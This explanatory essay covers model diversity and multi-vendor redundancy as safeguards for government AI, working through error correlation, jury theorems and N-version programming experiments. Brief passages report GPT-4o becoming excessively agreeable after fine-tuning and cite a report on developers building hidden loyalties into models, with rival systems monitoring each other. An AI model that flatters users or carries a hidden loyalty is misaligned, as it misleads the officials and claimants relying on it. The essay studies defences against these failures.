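# Model diversity and multi-vendor redundancy as safeguards for AI in government

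## What it means to give state functions to several AI systems

Governments that use AI to help decide cases can buy it from one company or from several. Multi-vendor redundancy means buying from several, so that one system can check another or replace it when it fails. Model diversity is how much those systems differ in design and behaviour. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have used both ideas for decades. Whether they work for AI depends largely on how different the available systems are.

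An imaginary benefits office decides 100,000 claims a year. A language model compares each claimant's form and supporting papers, such as payslips and perhaps a doctor's letter, with the rules and recommends that the office grant or refuse the claim. A caseworker signs the decision, usually without going through the file again. A recommendation is wrong if a careful official with the whole file and plenty of time would have decided the other way. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, a figure assumed here to keep the arithmetic easy, the office makes 5,000 wrong decisions a year.

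The office pays a vendor, a company that supplies an AI system to a public body, instead of building the model itself. The vendor is often the developer that trained the model, but it may be a contractor whose product runs on someone else's model. The best-known vendors sell frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models (which run ChatGPT) and Google's Gemini.

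Developers make such a model in two stages. In training, they run an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, through the program and adjust billions of internal numbers until the program is good at predicting how a text continues. In fine-tuning, they adjust the same numbers further, using a smaller set of example answers and ratings, so that the model follows instructions, keeps to a certain tone and declines certain requests.

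Faults can enter during pretraining or fine-tuning, and the stage affects whether a second vendor helps. *AI in Government*, an essay on the forum LessWrong (prue, 2025), recounts how OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively agreeable to its users in 2025, which OpenAI traced to changes in fine-tuning, including the use of users' up and down votes. An office that also had another developer's model could have compared the two and noticed the change. A misconception common in the web pages that every developer trains on is harder to catch this way, because the second vendor's model may repeat it.

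### Errors, bias and power

Supporters of using several vendors expect fewer shared errors, less shared bias and less power for any one developer. These benefits are often claimed together, but an office can get one without the others.

Shared errors are a concern because a single model repeats its mistakes. If it misreads a certain kind of payslip, it will probably do so all year, and thousands of affected claimants will get the same wrong answer. Two hundred caseworkers also make mistakes, but they do not all make the same one. Researchers call it a monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models with shared components. A second model that reads the payslip correctly would expose the error.

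Bias concerns who bears the errors, so two models can go wrong on different cases and still have the same bias. Suppose that 20,000 of the claimants send in papers in a foreign language, and that a model goes wrong on 9% of their claims and 4% of the other 80,000. It makes 1,800 wrong decisions in the first group and 3,200 in the second, or 5,000 in all. A second vendor's model could go wrong on a different set of 5,000 claims and have the same two error rates. No claimant would get a wrong answer from both models, but claimants with foreign-language papers would fare just as badly under either.

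A developer gains power over an office that depends on its systems. It might raise the price, withdraw the service or steer the model's recommendations. In serious cases this power is called capture, meaning that the developer can use the state's dependence to steer or coerce it. This power has little to do with accuracy. An office that splits 100,000 claims among three vendors, each with a 5% error rate, still makes 5,000 wrong decisions, but it can dismiss any one vendor and carry on with most of its work. An office that buys two very different models from one developer may catch many errors, but it depends on that developer as much as before.

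### Four ways to arrange several systems

How much of each benefit the office gets depends on what it does with the systems once it has them.

In voting, several systems decide every case and the majority answer stands. For example, an office might send each claim to models from three vendors and grant it if at least two recommend doing so. A vote corrects one model's mistake only when the other two get that claim right, so voting mainly corrects errors that the systems do not share. It also gives some protection against a developer that tampers with its own model, since one model can change the result only when the other two disagree.

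Voting can reduce errors for both groups and still widen the relative gap between them. If the error rates remain 9% for claimants with foreign papers and 4% for the rest, and the three models err independently within each group, the chance that at least two of them are wrong is about 2.3% for claimants with foreign papers and about 0.5% for the rest. Wrong decisions fall from 5,000 to about 830, but claimants with foreign papers, who are a fifth of the total, now receive 55% of them, up from 36%.

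Cross-checking needs only two systems. The second reviews the first, and disagreements go to a person. Since a claim can only succeed or fail, the systems disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. Suppose each system gets 5,000 claims wrong, and both get the same 2,000 of them wrong. Caseworkers then receive 6,000 files, 3,000 for each system's separate mistakes, and 2,000 wrong decisions go out with both systems in agreement. With no overlap, caseworkers would receive 10,000 files and could in principle catch every mistake. With complete overlap, they would receive none, and all 5,000 mistakes would stand. A short queue of disagreements can therefore mean that both systems are accurate or that both make the same mistakes, and the office cannot tell which from the queue alone. Cross-checking can also reduce bias if the reviewing system does not share it, and it makes tampering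 by one developer easier to notice.

In division, each vendor's system handles different cases, agencies or functions, with no overlap. The office might give housing claims to one vendor, disability claims to another and child benefit to a third. Only one system assesses each claim, so the average error rate stays the same. But a fault in one vendor's model, such as a bias or an update that makes it refuse valid claims, affects only that vendor's share of the work. Division also reduces any one developer's control over the office as a whole, although each developer still runs an entire function alone, and disability claimants have no alternative if their system fails.

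In a standby arrangement, one vendor's system does the daily work, and the office keeps a second vendor's system ready that decides nothing until it is needed. This gives the office continuity and a better position in negotiations, but it doesn't reduce errors or bias. The US Food and Drug Administration had to make such a switch in 2026. Its staff chatbot, Elsa, used Claude, and the agency began moving it to Gemini after the Trump administration banned Anthropic's products across the government, according to Alder (2026) in *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*. An agency with a real standby would have done the testing, the security approval and the rewriting of instructions beforehand. Without one, the work can take a long time. More than six months after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, it had moved about 90% of its classified work off the company's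 models, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

### Redundancy and diversity

An office could run the same model in three data centres, so that if one lost power, the other two would carry on and claimants would notice nothing. This is redundancy, which means having more than one system able to do the same job. It would not prevent the misread payslip, because all three copies have the same internal numbers and, apart from some random variation in their output, would misread it in the same way. Engineers use the term common-mode failure when several redundant systems fail at once from one shared cause. Their usual remedy is design diversity, which means deliberately building the redundant systems differently so that they fail on different cases.

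One precedent that prue offers for government AI shows how easily redundancy can be confused with diversity. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Department of Defense's second-source policy for semiconductors required at least two separate plants to be able to make any critical electronic component. That protected the military against a fire, a strike or a bankrupt supplier. But a second plant that makes the same chip also reproduces any flaw in the chip's design. So the policy is a good precedent for redundancy, but most of what prue hopes for from several AI models, such as catching one model's peculiar errors, requires diversity, for which the policy is a weak precedent.

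The four arrangements differ in whether they need redundancy, diversity or both. Standby needs only redundancy if the danger is that a vendor goes bankrupt or withdraws, since even a near-identical model from another company would do. Voting and cross-checking are close to useless without diversity. Division uses no redundancy, as each system has its own work. Limiting a developer's power depends on separate ownership and control, however similar the models may be.

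The number of contracts is therefore a poor measure of diversity or redundancy. Two vendors may sell products that run on the same model. For example, prue mentions contractors such as the data-analysis company Palantir, which build other companies' models into their own products and could spread one model's tendencies to many agencies. Developers with separate models may also depend on the same hardware. In 2025 most advanced AI ran on Nvidia processors, and prue points out that a single flaw in their firmware could disable several government systems at once.

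### Who has proposed it for government

In the same essay, prue makes the most direct proposal, called "ensemble governance". For critical analyses and decisions, prue wants governments to combine the outputs of several diverse models, so that each checks the others and a human remains accountable. Large general models would handle broad, open-ended problems, and smaller specialised ones, which are easier to explain and audit, would handle particular functions. National security, the courts and essential infrastructure would face the strictest requirements for diversity, testing and human oversight, and less critical uses would face lighter ones. Cities or states could run the first pilots. The essay does not place benefits decisions in either tier. A single claim matters little to the state, but having one model decide 100,000 claims a year might well justify stricter treatment.

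Ensemble governance is an unfinished design. The essay doesn't say how to combine the models' outputs or what officials should do when the models disagree, so the design could end up as voting or as cross-checking, which have quite different drawbacks. The essay also reports no trial. The main reason for doubt, which prue supplies, is that the leading models share core elements of their architecture, train on overlapping data and go through similar fine-tuning, so their failures may coincide. In a scenario that prue admits is "somewhat absurd", several governments' systems all mistake minor military drills for preparations for war, and officials do not question the advice because it is so uniform. Even if that scenario is unlikely, similar systems can make the same mistake, so their agreement is good evidence only to the extent that they could have disagreed.

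In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make a similar recommendation for a different reason. They advise governments to procure AI for critical systems from multiple independent providers, chiefly because a developer could build hidden loyalties into its models. Their proposals include two of the arrangements. Systems from rival AI projects could monitor each other in high-stakes settings (cross-checking), and several companies could each supply part of a country's autonomous military systems (division). They define independence more strictly than prue. If all the suppliers use AI from one project to design or run their products, that project could subvert every one of them, so the underlying models must be diverse too. Their report is about AI far more capable than the models of 2025, and it doesn't claim that using several providers would lower the rate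 of ordinary mistakes.

### Government use in late 2026

Buying from several vendors is already common in the US government, mainly to give staff a choice of models. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, has government-wide agreements under the name OneGov. OpenAI's runs through 2028, according to Will (2026), in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, reports that Anthropic's gives agencies 40% off their usage of Claude with no minimum purchase, and that Google was offering Gemini for $0.47 per agency in late October. Agencies can also experiment with models on USAi, a shared platform that GSA launched in August 2025 for free and now charges for, according to Bracken (2026), in *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?*.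 The Pentagon's portal, GenAI.mil, has offered ChatGPT and Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, alongside Gemini since August 31. Officials cited the models' different strengths and the wish to avoid dependence on one vendor, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. About 3 million military and civilian workers have access, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*. An employee who picks one of three chatbots for a task is practising something close to division, and gets no second opinion without asking for one. Having a choice of vendors also doesn't mean that an agency can easily change. Alder reported that in October the US health department announced an award to Anthropic without competition, saying that only Claude could continue its existing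 service and that a competition among several vendors would follow. In Britain, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) describes a public sector that depends on a few large technology companies, including Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business AWS, and a government "worryingly comfortable" with that dependence.

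## How correlated errors reduce the value of redundancy

The mathematical argument for asking several systems instead of one goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. Suppose a group decides by majority between two answers, one of which is correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, the theorem assumes that each member is right more often than wrong, with the same probability, and that members are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these conditions, adding members makes the majority more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

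Errors are independent if one system's mistake on a case doesn't change the odds that another system gets that case wrong. If the benefits office uses three independent systems, each wrong on 5% of claims (p = 0.05), the majority is wrong when either all three or exactly two are wrong. The probability that all three are wrong is p³. The probability that exactly two are wrong is 3p²(1−p), because there are three possible pairs. The total is 3p² − 2p³, or 0.725%, so the office would make 725 wrong decisions a year instead of the 5,000 it would make with one system. Five independent systems would reduce this to about 116, and seven to about 19.

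### Error correlation

Now suppose that on half of all claims, picked at random, the three systems are either all right or all wrong, with the usual 5% chance of error. On the other half, they err independently as before. Each system is still wrong on 5% of claims, so an office that tested them one at a time would notice no difference. But the majority is now wrong on 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 0.725% = 2.86% of claims, or about 2,860. Voting prevents about 2,140 wrong decisions instead of 4,275, half as many.

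Error correlation, written ρ, measures this overlap. If two systems have the same error rate p, then

ρ = (share of claims both get wrong − p²) / (p − p²).

The p² term is the overlap expected by chance, here 0.25%, or 250 claims. With the common draw, any two systems are both wrong on 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 0.25% = 2.625% of claims, which gives ρ = (2.625 − 0.25) / (5 − 0.25) = 0.5. In the cross-checking example, where two systems shared 2,000 of their 5,000 errors, the correlation is about 0.37.

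If the models' errors had a correlation of 0.5, cross-checking would send caseworkers 4,750 disagreements and miss 2,625 shared errors, compared with 9,500 and 250 if the errors were independent.

Correlation also makes unanimity less reassuring. Three independent systems would all be wrong on 12 or 13 claims a year. With the common draw, they are all wrong on about 2,500, so nearly nine in ten of the office's wrong decisions are unanimous. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) reports a simulation of the same effect with 14 advisers, each 70% accurate. Independent advisers would all be wrong on about one question in twenty million. With correlations of 0.2 and 0.5, they were all wrong on about one in 2,000 and one in 66. These correlations are between the hidden scores that determine the advisers' answers, and they are usually higher than the correlations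 between errors. At the office's 5% error rate, a hidden correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an error correlation of only about 0.2.

### The effective number of systems

How many independent systems are three correlated ones worth? Score each wrong answer 1 and each right answer 0, and take the average score of N systems on a claim. If the systems are independent, the variance of that average is p(1−p)/N. Correlation adds a term for every pair, and the variance becomes p(1−p)(1+(N−1)ρ)/N. A smaller number of independent systems would have the same variance, namely

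N / (1+(N−1)ρ).

This is the effective number of systems. For three systems with ρ = 0.5, it is 1.5. As N grows, it approaches 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.5 any number of vendors is worth fewer than two independent ones.

| Systems voting | Wrong decisions, independent errors | Wrong decisions, ρ = 0.5 (common draw) | Effective number at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 |
| 3 | 725 | 2,860 | 1.5 |
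| 5 | 116 | 2,560 | 1.67 |
| 7 | 19 | 2,510 | 1.75 |
| Very many | almost 0 | 2,500 | almost 2 |

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, credit the formula to the survey statistician Leslie Kish and apply it to language models estimating quantities. They found that thirty answers from one model were worth about 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models about 1.65. The models were small and the questions were much more open-ended than a benefits claim, so these numbers may not apply to the office.

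The formula is exact for averages but only approximate for majority votes. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses the effective number to predict the majority's error rate by assuming that the vote count follows a bell curve. For the office's three systems, this predicts an error rate of about 0.6%, but the true rate is 2.86%. The effective number is more useful for estimating when adding vendors stops helping than for predicting how often the majority will be wrong.

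The lowest error rate a committee can reach also depends on the form of the correlation. According to *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), a majority's error rate falls exponentially towards zero as the committee grows if its members' errors are independent, but levels off above zero if they are correlated. The paper models the correlation through hidden scores. If these scores have a correlation of 0.5 and each member has a 5% error rate, even a committee of unlimited size would get 1% of claims wrong, or 1,000 a year.

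### Why separately built systems fail together

Systems can fail together because they share components, but also because they face the same hard cases. In a NASA report, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modeled the second cause for safety-critical programs such as flight control software. They considered all the programs that different programmers might write to one specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of those programs that would fail on it. Later authors call θ(x) the difficulty of the input.

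Now pick two programs at random, with no contact between their programmers. On a given input, both fail with probability θ(x)². Over all inputs, the chance that both fail is the average of θ(x)². The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

chance that both fail = p² + variance of θ.

A variance is never negative, and this one is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise the two programs fail together more often than they would by chance, however carefully a manager keeps the teams apart. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected if they were independent. This is because tails on one coin makes the second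 condition more likely, which makes tails on the other coin more likely. In the same way, one system's mistake suggests that the claim was hard, which makes the other system more likely to get it wrong too.

The office has already seen a mild example of this. When each system is wrong on 9% of claims with foreign-language papers and 4% of the rest, the variance of difficulty is 0.2 × 0.04² + 0.8 × 0.01² = 0.0004. Two systems are then both wrong on 0.29% of claims, compared with 0.25% if their errors were independent. Three such systems leave about 830 wrong decisions instead of 725. The effect is small because the two groups of claims do not differ much in difficulty.

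Redundancy loses more of its value when errors cluster in a few very hard cases. Eckhardt and Lee assumed a distribution they thought plausible, in which no program failed on about 99% of inputs and at most a tenth of programs failed on any of the others. Five programs would have been enough to bring the failure rate below one in a billion if they had failed independently, but in this model it took seventeen. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficult real inputs are, so the figure of seventeen illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast.

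If most systems fail on some cases, adding systems can increase the number of errors. Suppose that 5,000 of the office's claims are misleading enough that each system gets 60% of them wrong, and that each system makes its other 2,000 errors among the remaining 95,000 claims. One system makes 5,000 wrong decisions. Three make about 3,360, because voting removes nearly all the errors on ordinary claims. Five make about 3,420, and a very large panel would make 5,000 because it would get every misleading claim wrong. Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern in one of their examples, where seven versions did better than any larger number.

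Some evidence suggests that AI systems share hard cases in this way. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) traced many of the joint failures of AI-written programs to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. But the Eckhardt-Lee formula describes an average over all the pairs an office might buy, and a particular pair may do better or worse. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that nobody can estimate θ(x) for a new project, because that would take many independently written programs. The office would have to measure how much the errors of its actual systems overlap.

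### Making different cases hard

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every programmer draws from the same population of programs, so that the same inputs are hard for all of them. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. A manager might require one team to use a different programming language or testing method, and the two methods, A and B, would then have separate difficulty functions. The chance that both programs fail becomes

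p(A) × p(B) + covariance of θ(A) and θ(B).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if the inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, in which case the two programs fail together less often than independent ones would.

Suppose that half the office's claims are handwritten and half are typed. System A is wrong on 9% of handwritten claims and 1% of typed ones, and system B has the opposite rates, so each is wrong on 5% overall. If their errors are independent within each type of claim, both are wrong on 0.09 × 0.01 = 0.09% of claims, or 90 a year. Two systems with A's error rates would both be wrong on 410 claims a year under the same assumption. If errors were independent across all claims, the figure would be 250.

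Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. In the Knight-Leveson experiment, 27 programmers separately wrote versions of the same program, and the data showed a positive correlation between two groups of programs. An experiment with deliberately seeded errors showed a negative correlation, but Littlewood and colleagues call that experiment contrived. They still expect forced diversity to help, because a positive covariance does less damage when somewhat different inputs are hard for the two methods.

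Adding a different system also helps less if that system is less accurate. If a third system, C, is wrong on 10% of handwritten claims and 30% of typed ones, its errors are negatively correlated with A's. Yet A and C would both be wrong on 600 claims, compared with 410 for two systems of type A. An office comparing vendors should therefore look at the number of errors two systems share as well as the correlation.

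These results apply to a pair of systems that fails only when both systems fail. Cross-checking fits this description if caseworkers resolve every disagreement correctly. The results do not fully carry over to voting. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for the best mix of methods in a two-out-of-three vote, and Littlewood and colleagues note that three diverse programs can do worse than three built by one method. A vote goes wrong when any two systems fail together, so a third system adds protection but also creates two more pairs that can outvote the correct one.

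### Jury theorems for dependent voters

Political scientists and philosophers have studied the same problem in juries and electorates. In one classical model, voters copy an opinion leader with some probability. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) expresses that model in terms of covariance and correlation. The office's common draw works much like such a leader, except that all the systems follow it on the same claims.

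In 1992 the political scientist Krishna Ladha proved that a jury theorem can do without independence if the average correlation between pairs of voters is low enough. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, state the result as a guarantee. For n voters with average accuracy a, the majority is right with probability at least

d² / (σ² + d²), where d = n(a − ½)

and σ² is the variance of the number of correct votes, which grows with every positive correlation. For the office's three systems, d = 1.35 and, at ρ = 0.5, σ² = 0.285. The guarantee is then about 86.5%, or no more than about 13,500 wrong decisions. That is far above the 2,860 of the common draw because the guarantee has to cover every pattern of errors with the same pairwise correlations.

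Suppose instead that all three systems are wrong together on 250 claims, and each pair is also wrong together on a separate set of 2,375. Each system is still wrong on 5,000 claims and each pair still shares 2,625 errors, so comparing the systems two at a time would give the same figures as before. Yet the majority is wrong on 3 × 2,375 + 250 = 7,375 claims, more than any one system alone. Real vendors' systems are unlikely to fail in such a neat pattern, but an office that plans to use majority voting should count how often the majority is wrong on test cases rather than rely on pairwise correlations.

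Ladha's result also shows why negative correlation is valuable. In an extreme case, three systems are each wrong on a different third of all claims. Each is only 67% accurate, but their majority vote is always right because no two are wrong on the same claim.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, distinguish causal from probabilistic independence. Opinions are causally independent if none of them influences another, but common causes can still make them correlated. In one of their examples, sunny weather makes all the jurors in a trial more inclined to see good in the defendant, so if one juror votes to acquit, the others are more likely to as well. For the benefits office, a blurred scan or a misleading doctor's letter could be such a common cause, because separate vendors read the same file even if they exchange nothing.

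Looking only at claims with the same common causes does not restore Condorcet's result. Among claims with equally blurred scans, for example, the systems' errors might well be independent. But the result also requires each voter to be usually right, and on some kinds of claims the shared evidence misleads most systems. *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) proves a more modest theorem, in which large groups do better than small ones but remain fallible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, as a group grows, its chance of being right approaches the chance that the evidence favours the truth, plus half the chance that it favours neither side.

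That theorem holds if cases on which a voter is right 60% of the time are at least as common as cases on which the voter is right 40% of the time, and likewise for every other pair of percentages that add up to 100. Eckhardt and Lee used essentially the same condition in 1985 to guarantee that several programs do at least as well as one on average. The office with 5,000 misleading claims has many claims at 40% accuracy and none at 60%, so it doesn't meet this condition, and five systems could do worse than three. Whether a larger panel helps a real office therefore depends on how many of its claims would mislead most systems, which the average error rate doesn't show.

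### Biases that every system shares

A bias that all the systems share is the extreme case of a common cause, and voting cannot remove it. Suppose every available model treats a legitimate kind of foreign payslip as a forgery. This causes 1,000 of each system's 5,000 errors, and the other 4,000 are independent. Three systems voting together would make about 1,470 wrong decisions, 1,000 of them affecting claimants with those payslips. Those claimants' share of the wrong decisions would rise from 20% to 68%, and their chance of a correct decision would not improve, even if the government added ten more vendors with the same bias.

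The same holds for averages. If every system overestimates a claimant's income by the same amount and also makes an independent error, averaging shrinks the independent errors but not the shared one. Fortuna and Bertalanič observed something close to this. In their main experiment, 15 models tended on average to overestimate, and their combined answer was as biased as the average individual model. Independent biases would have shrunk by a factor of about 3.9. Adjusting the estimates using questions with known answers removed the overall bias, but the models' shared errors on particular questions remained. A benefits office could make a similar check only with claims whose correct outcomes it had established separately, for instance by having careful officials review the full file for each claim in a random sample and decide it without seeing any system's recommendation.

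## What multi-version software shows about independent development

Software engineers dealt with shared errors decades before governments began to buy AI. In 1978, engineers were already using three copies of hardware components in case one wore out, but copies of one program would all share its design mistakes. That year the computer scientists Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which several teams (N of them) separately write the same program from one specification, the document that sets out what the program must do. Every version then runs on every input, and the system uses the majority's output.

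Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention arguments that the method could let developers save on testing, use versions less reliable than a single program would have to be, and even get versions from hobbyists by mail order. These arguments depended on the versions failing independently, which no earlier experiment had properly tested.

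### Twenty-seven programmers and one specification

John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each write a program for an imaginary missile defence system. The program took up to 100 radar points, worked out which of fifteen mostly geometrical conditions they met, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same mistakes from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. They counted a program as failing on an input if any of its 241 results differed from those of a heavily tested reference program.

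The programs were individually reliable, with six never failing and the worst failing on just under 1% of inputs. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures had been independent, there would have been about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities, so using two universities did not prevent students from making the same mistakes. One shared fault involved checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by testing whether the angle at one of the points is zero or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot one of the two cases. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs.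 Knight and Leveson thought the specification did not cause this or any other shared fault. The students had found the same things difficult, and said so when asked.

Avizienis and several former students objected that a stricter development process would have removed most of these faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that nobody had shown this. A NASA group had meanwhile tested 20 programs written by a method much closer to the one Avizienis favoured, and found that they did not fail independently either.

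Programs can also fail together because of different mistakes. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes one way this happens, called error masking. Suppose the benefits office may grant a claim only if the claimant meets every condition, and half of all claimants clearly fail the residence condition. A system that misjudges the income of one of those claimants still correctly refuses the claim. Mistakes about income or savings therefore change the outcome only in the other half. If two systems are each wrong on 10% of those claims, independently, each is still wrong on 5% of all claims. But both are now wrong on the same 500 claims a year instead of 250, even if one misjudges income and the other savings. The missile specification combined its conditions in a similar way, and Bishop thinks it may be something of a worst case for this effect.

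Knight and Leveson found ten times as many joint failures as expected, but the expected number was tiny. Their counts imply that an average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs and that an average pair failed together on 13. If the programs are treated as equally reliable, that is an error correlation of only about 0.02. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) calculated from the same data that an average group of three, deciding by majority, failed on 37 inputs in a million, about one-nineteenth as many as an average single program. If failures had been independent, the group would have failed on about one. That difference is serious in a system that must almost never fail, but it would hardly matter to the benefits office, whose systems are wrong on 5% of claims. If their errors had a correlation of 0.02, in the form of the common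 draw, three systems would leave about 810 wrong decisions, compared with 725 if the errors were independent.

### The same specification, written by AI

In 2026 Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which write, run and correct programs with little human help. They combined 23 models, from developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers then ran these programs on a million inputs. Twenty-seven of them never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

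Most of these joint failures came from a single geometrical mistake. Two of the fifteen conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points and checked whether it was small enough. But when the points are nearly in line, that circle can be enormous, even though a much smaller one, drawn around the two outermost points, contains all three. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in the work of several agents. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs written by different agents, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

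Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. But the worst groups failed 419 times, about as often as an ordinary faulty program alone.

The averages also slightly overstate the benefit of voting, because one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and any two better programs could outvote it. Voting did much less against the circle mistake. The published figures imply that about 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, so a program picked at random had a 38% chance of being one of them. A group of three fails on those inputs if it includes at least two such programs, and about 31% of the groups did. Using three suppliers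 instead of one therefore offers little protection against a mistake that more than a third of suppliers make.

Both experiments used the same specification and a million inputs, so their results can be compared. Voting among three versions removed about 95% of the students' failures but only 66% of the agents'. This suggests that the AI systems, despite coming from rival companies, were less diverse than the computer science students. However, the comparison rests on one small program, and each combination of agent, model and language produced only one version of it. The specification is also decades old, so it, or solutions to it, may have been in the models' training data.

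In a much broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five programming languages, with three styles of instruction. They discarded programs that failed a few basic tests and compared the rest on about 30 tests per problem. They then calculated how much voting would have raised the rate of fully correct solutions if the programs in a group had failed independently, and measured what share of that gain each group achieved. Groups of three achieved 43% of it and groups of five 44%. When one model had written all the versions, the figures were 27% and 24%. Using different programming languages made a modest difference, and changing the instructions made almost none, even when the researchers asked for unconventional solutions.

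If the benefits office achieved 0.43 of the possible gain, using three systems would reduce its wrong decisions from 5,000 to about 3,160. If it instead consulted one model three times and achieved 0.27, about 3,850 would remain. The comparison is loose because a contest program counts as correct only if it passes every test. The models were also small or fairly old by late 2026, and the failures of the stronger ones in the study were less similar. But part of the overlap arises because some tests are harder than others, and an office's claims also vary in difficulty.

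Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the partly correct programs to find out why they failed. In one problem, most of the 34 programs that failed had the same underlying fault, although the 34 failed in 16 different patterns. The faulty programs used totals, such as the size of a grid, to judge whether values on the grid were connected, and ignored how the values were arranged. Two benefits systems could likewise refuse different claimants for the same bad reason, for instance by relying on the total deposits in a bank statement without checking where the money came from. An office that compared only outcomes might conclude that the two systems were good checks on each other, until a change in the kinds of claims it received made them fail together.

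### One good version or several

Redundancy can be worth paying for even if the versions do not fail independently. The software engineer Les Hatton argued this in *N-version design versus one good version* (1997), against the pessimism that followed the Knight-Leveson experiment. He concluded that several diverse versions working in parallel were significantly better than even one state-of-the-art version, especially where failure is expensive. He compared what a developer could get for the same effort. If three ordinary programs and a vote fail 19 times less often than one ordinary program, a single program would need the same improvement to match them, and Hatton did not think the best methods of the time could deliver it.

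Littlewood, Popov and Strigini replied that the benefit of voting changes as programs improve. When they removed the worst programs from the Knight-Leveson data one at a time, the advantage of three programs over one fell from 19 times to 7, then rose unevenly to as much as 92. In data from the NASA programs, tested under six conditions, the advantage tended to shrink as the programs became more reliable. Voting reduced failures by a factor of 64 in a condition where single programs failed on 0.6% of inputs, but by a factor of only about 2 where they were most reliable. Littlewood and colleagues acknowledged that neither experiment was designed for this question, but they thought the conflicting results showed that nobody can assume diversity will always be better value. According to *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), the computer scientist Lui Sha asked in 2001 whether a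 team with limited time and money should spend it on one program or three, and almost always favored one.

The AI experiments give some support to both camps. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, the best single model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, solved problems with a reliability of 0.98, and no combination did better. The most reliable pairing that included it reached 0.97. In the repetition of the missile experiment, none of the programs from OpenAI's Codex agent failed, so a buyer who had chosen Codex alone would have done better than with many groups of three. But this would have been hard to know in advance, because all 48 programs had passed the acceptance tests. The faulty ones were found only by running the programs on a million further inputs and checking their answers against those of a reference program.

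The costs have changed since Hatton and Sha wrote. A second team of programmers roughly doubled the cost of development, but a second model's opinion on a benefits claim is probably cheap compared with a caseworker's time. Using only one model would therefore save an office little money, unless it also counts the work of resolving disagreements. In the earlier examples, that work came to several thousand files a year. The same caseworkers could instead review claims chosen at random or the kinds of claims the single model is known to handle poorly. An office would have to compare these two uses of caseworkers' time on its own cases, starting with the best model it can find.

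### How aviation and nuclear engineers use diversity

Airliners and nuclear plants have used diverse software since at least the 1980s, partly because testing alone cannot establish the reliability they need. Aviation rules require that no catastrophic failure of the flight controls be expected in the whole life of all aircraft of one type. Engineers usually take this to mean a failure rate below one in a billion per flight hour (Littlewood and colleagues, 2001), and no practical test could last long enough to confirm that. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot establish independence at that level either. A designer therefore cannot justify a reliability claim simply by multiplying two small failure rates.

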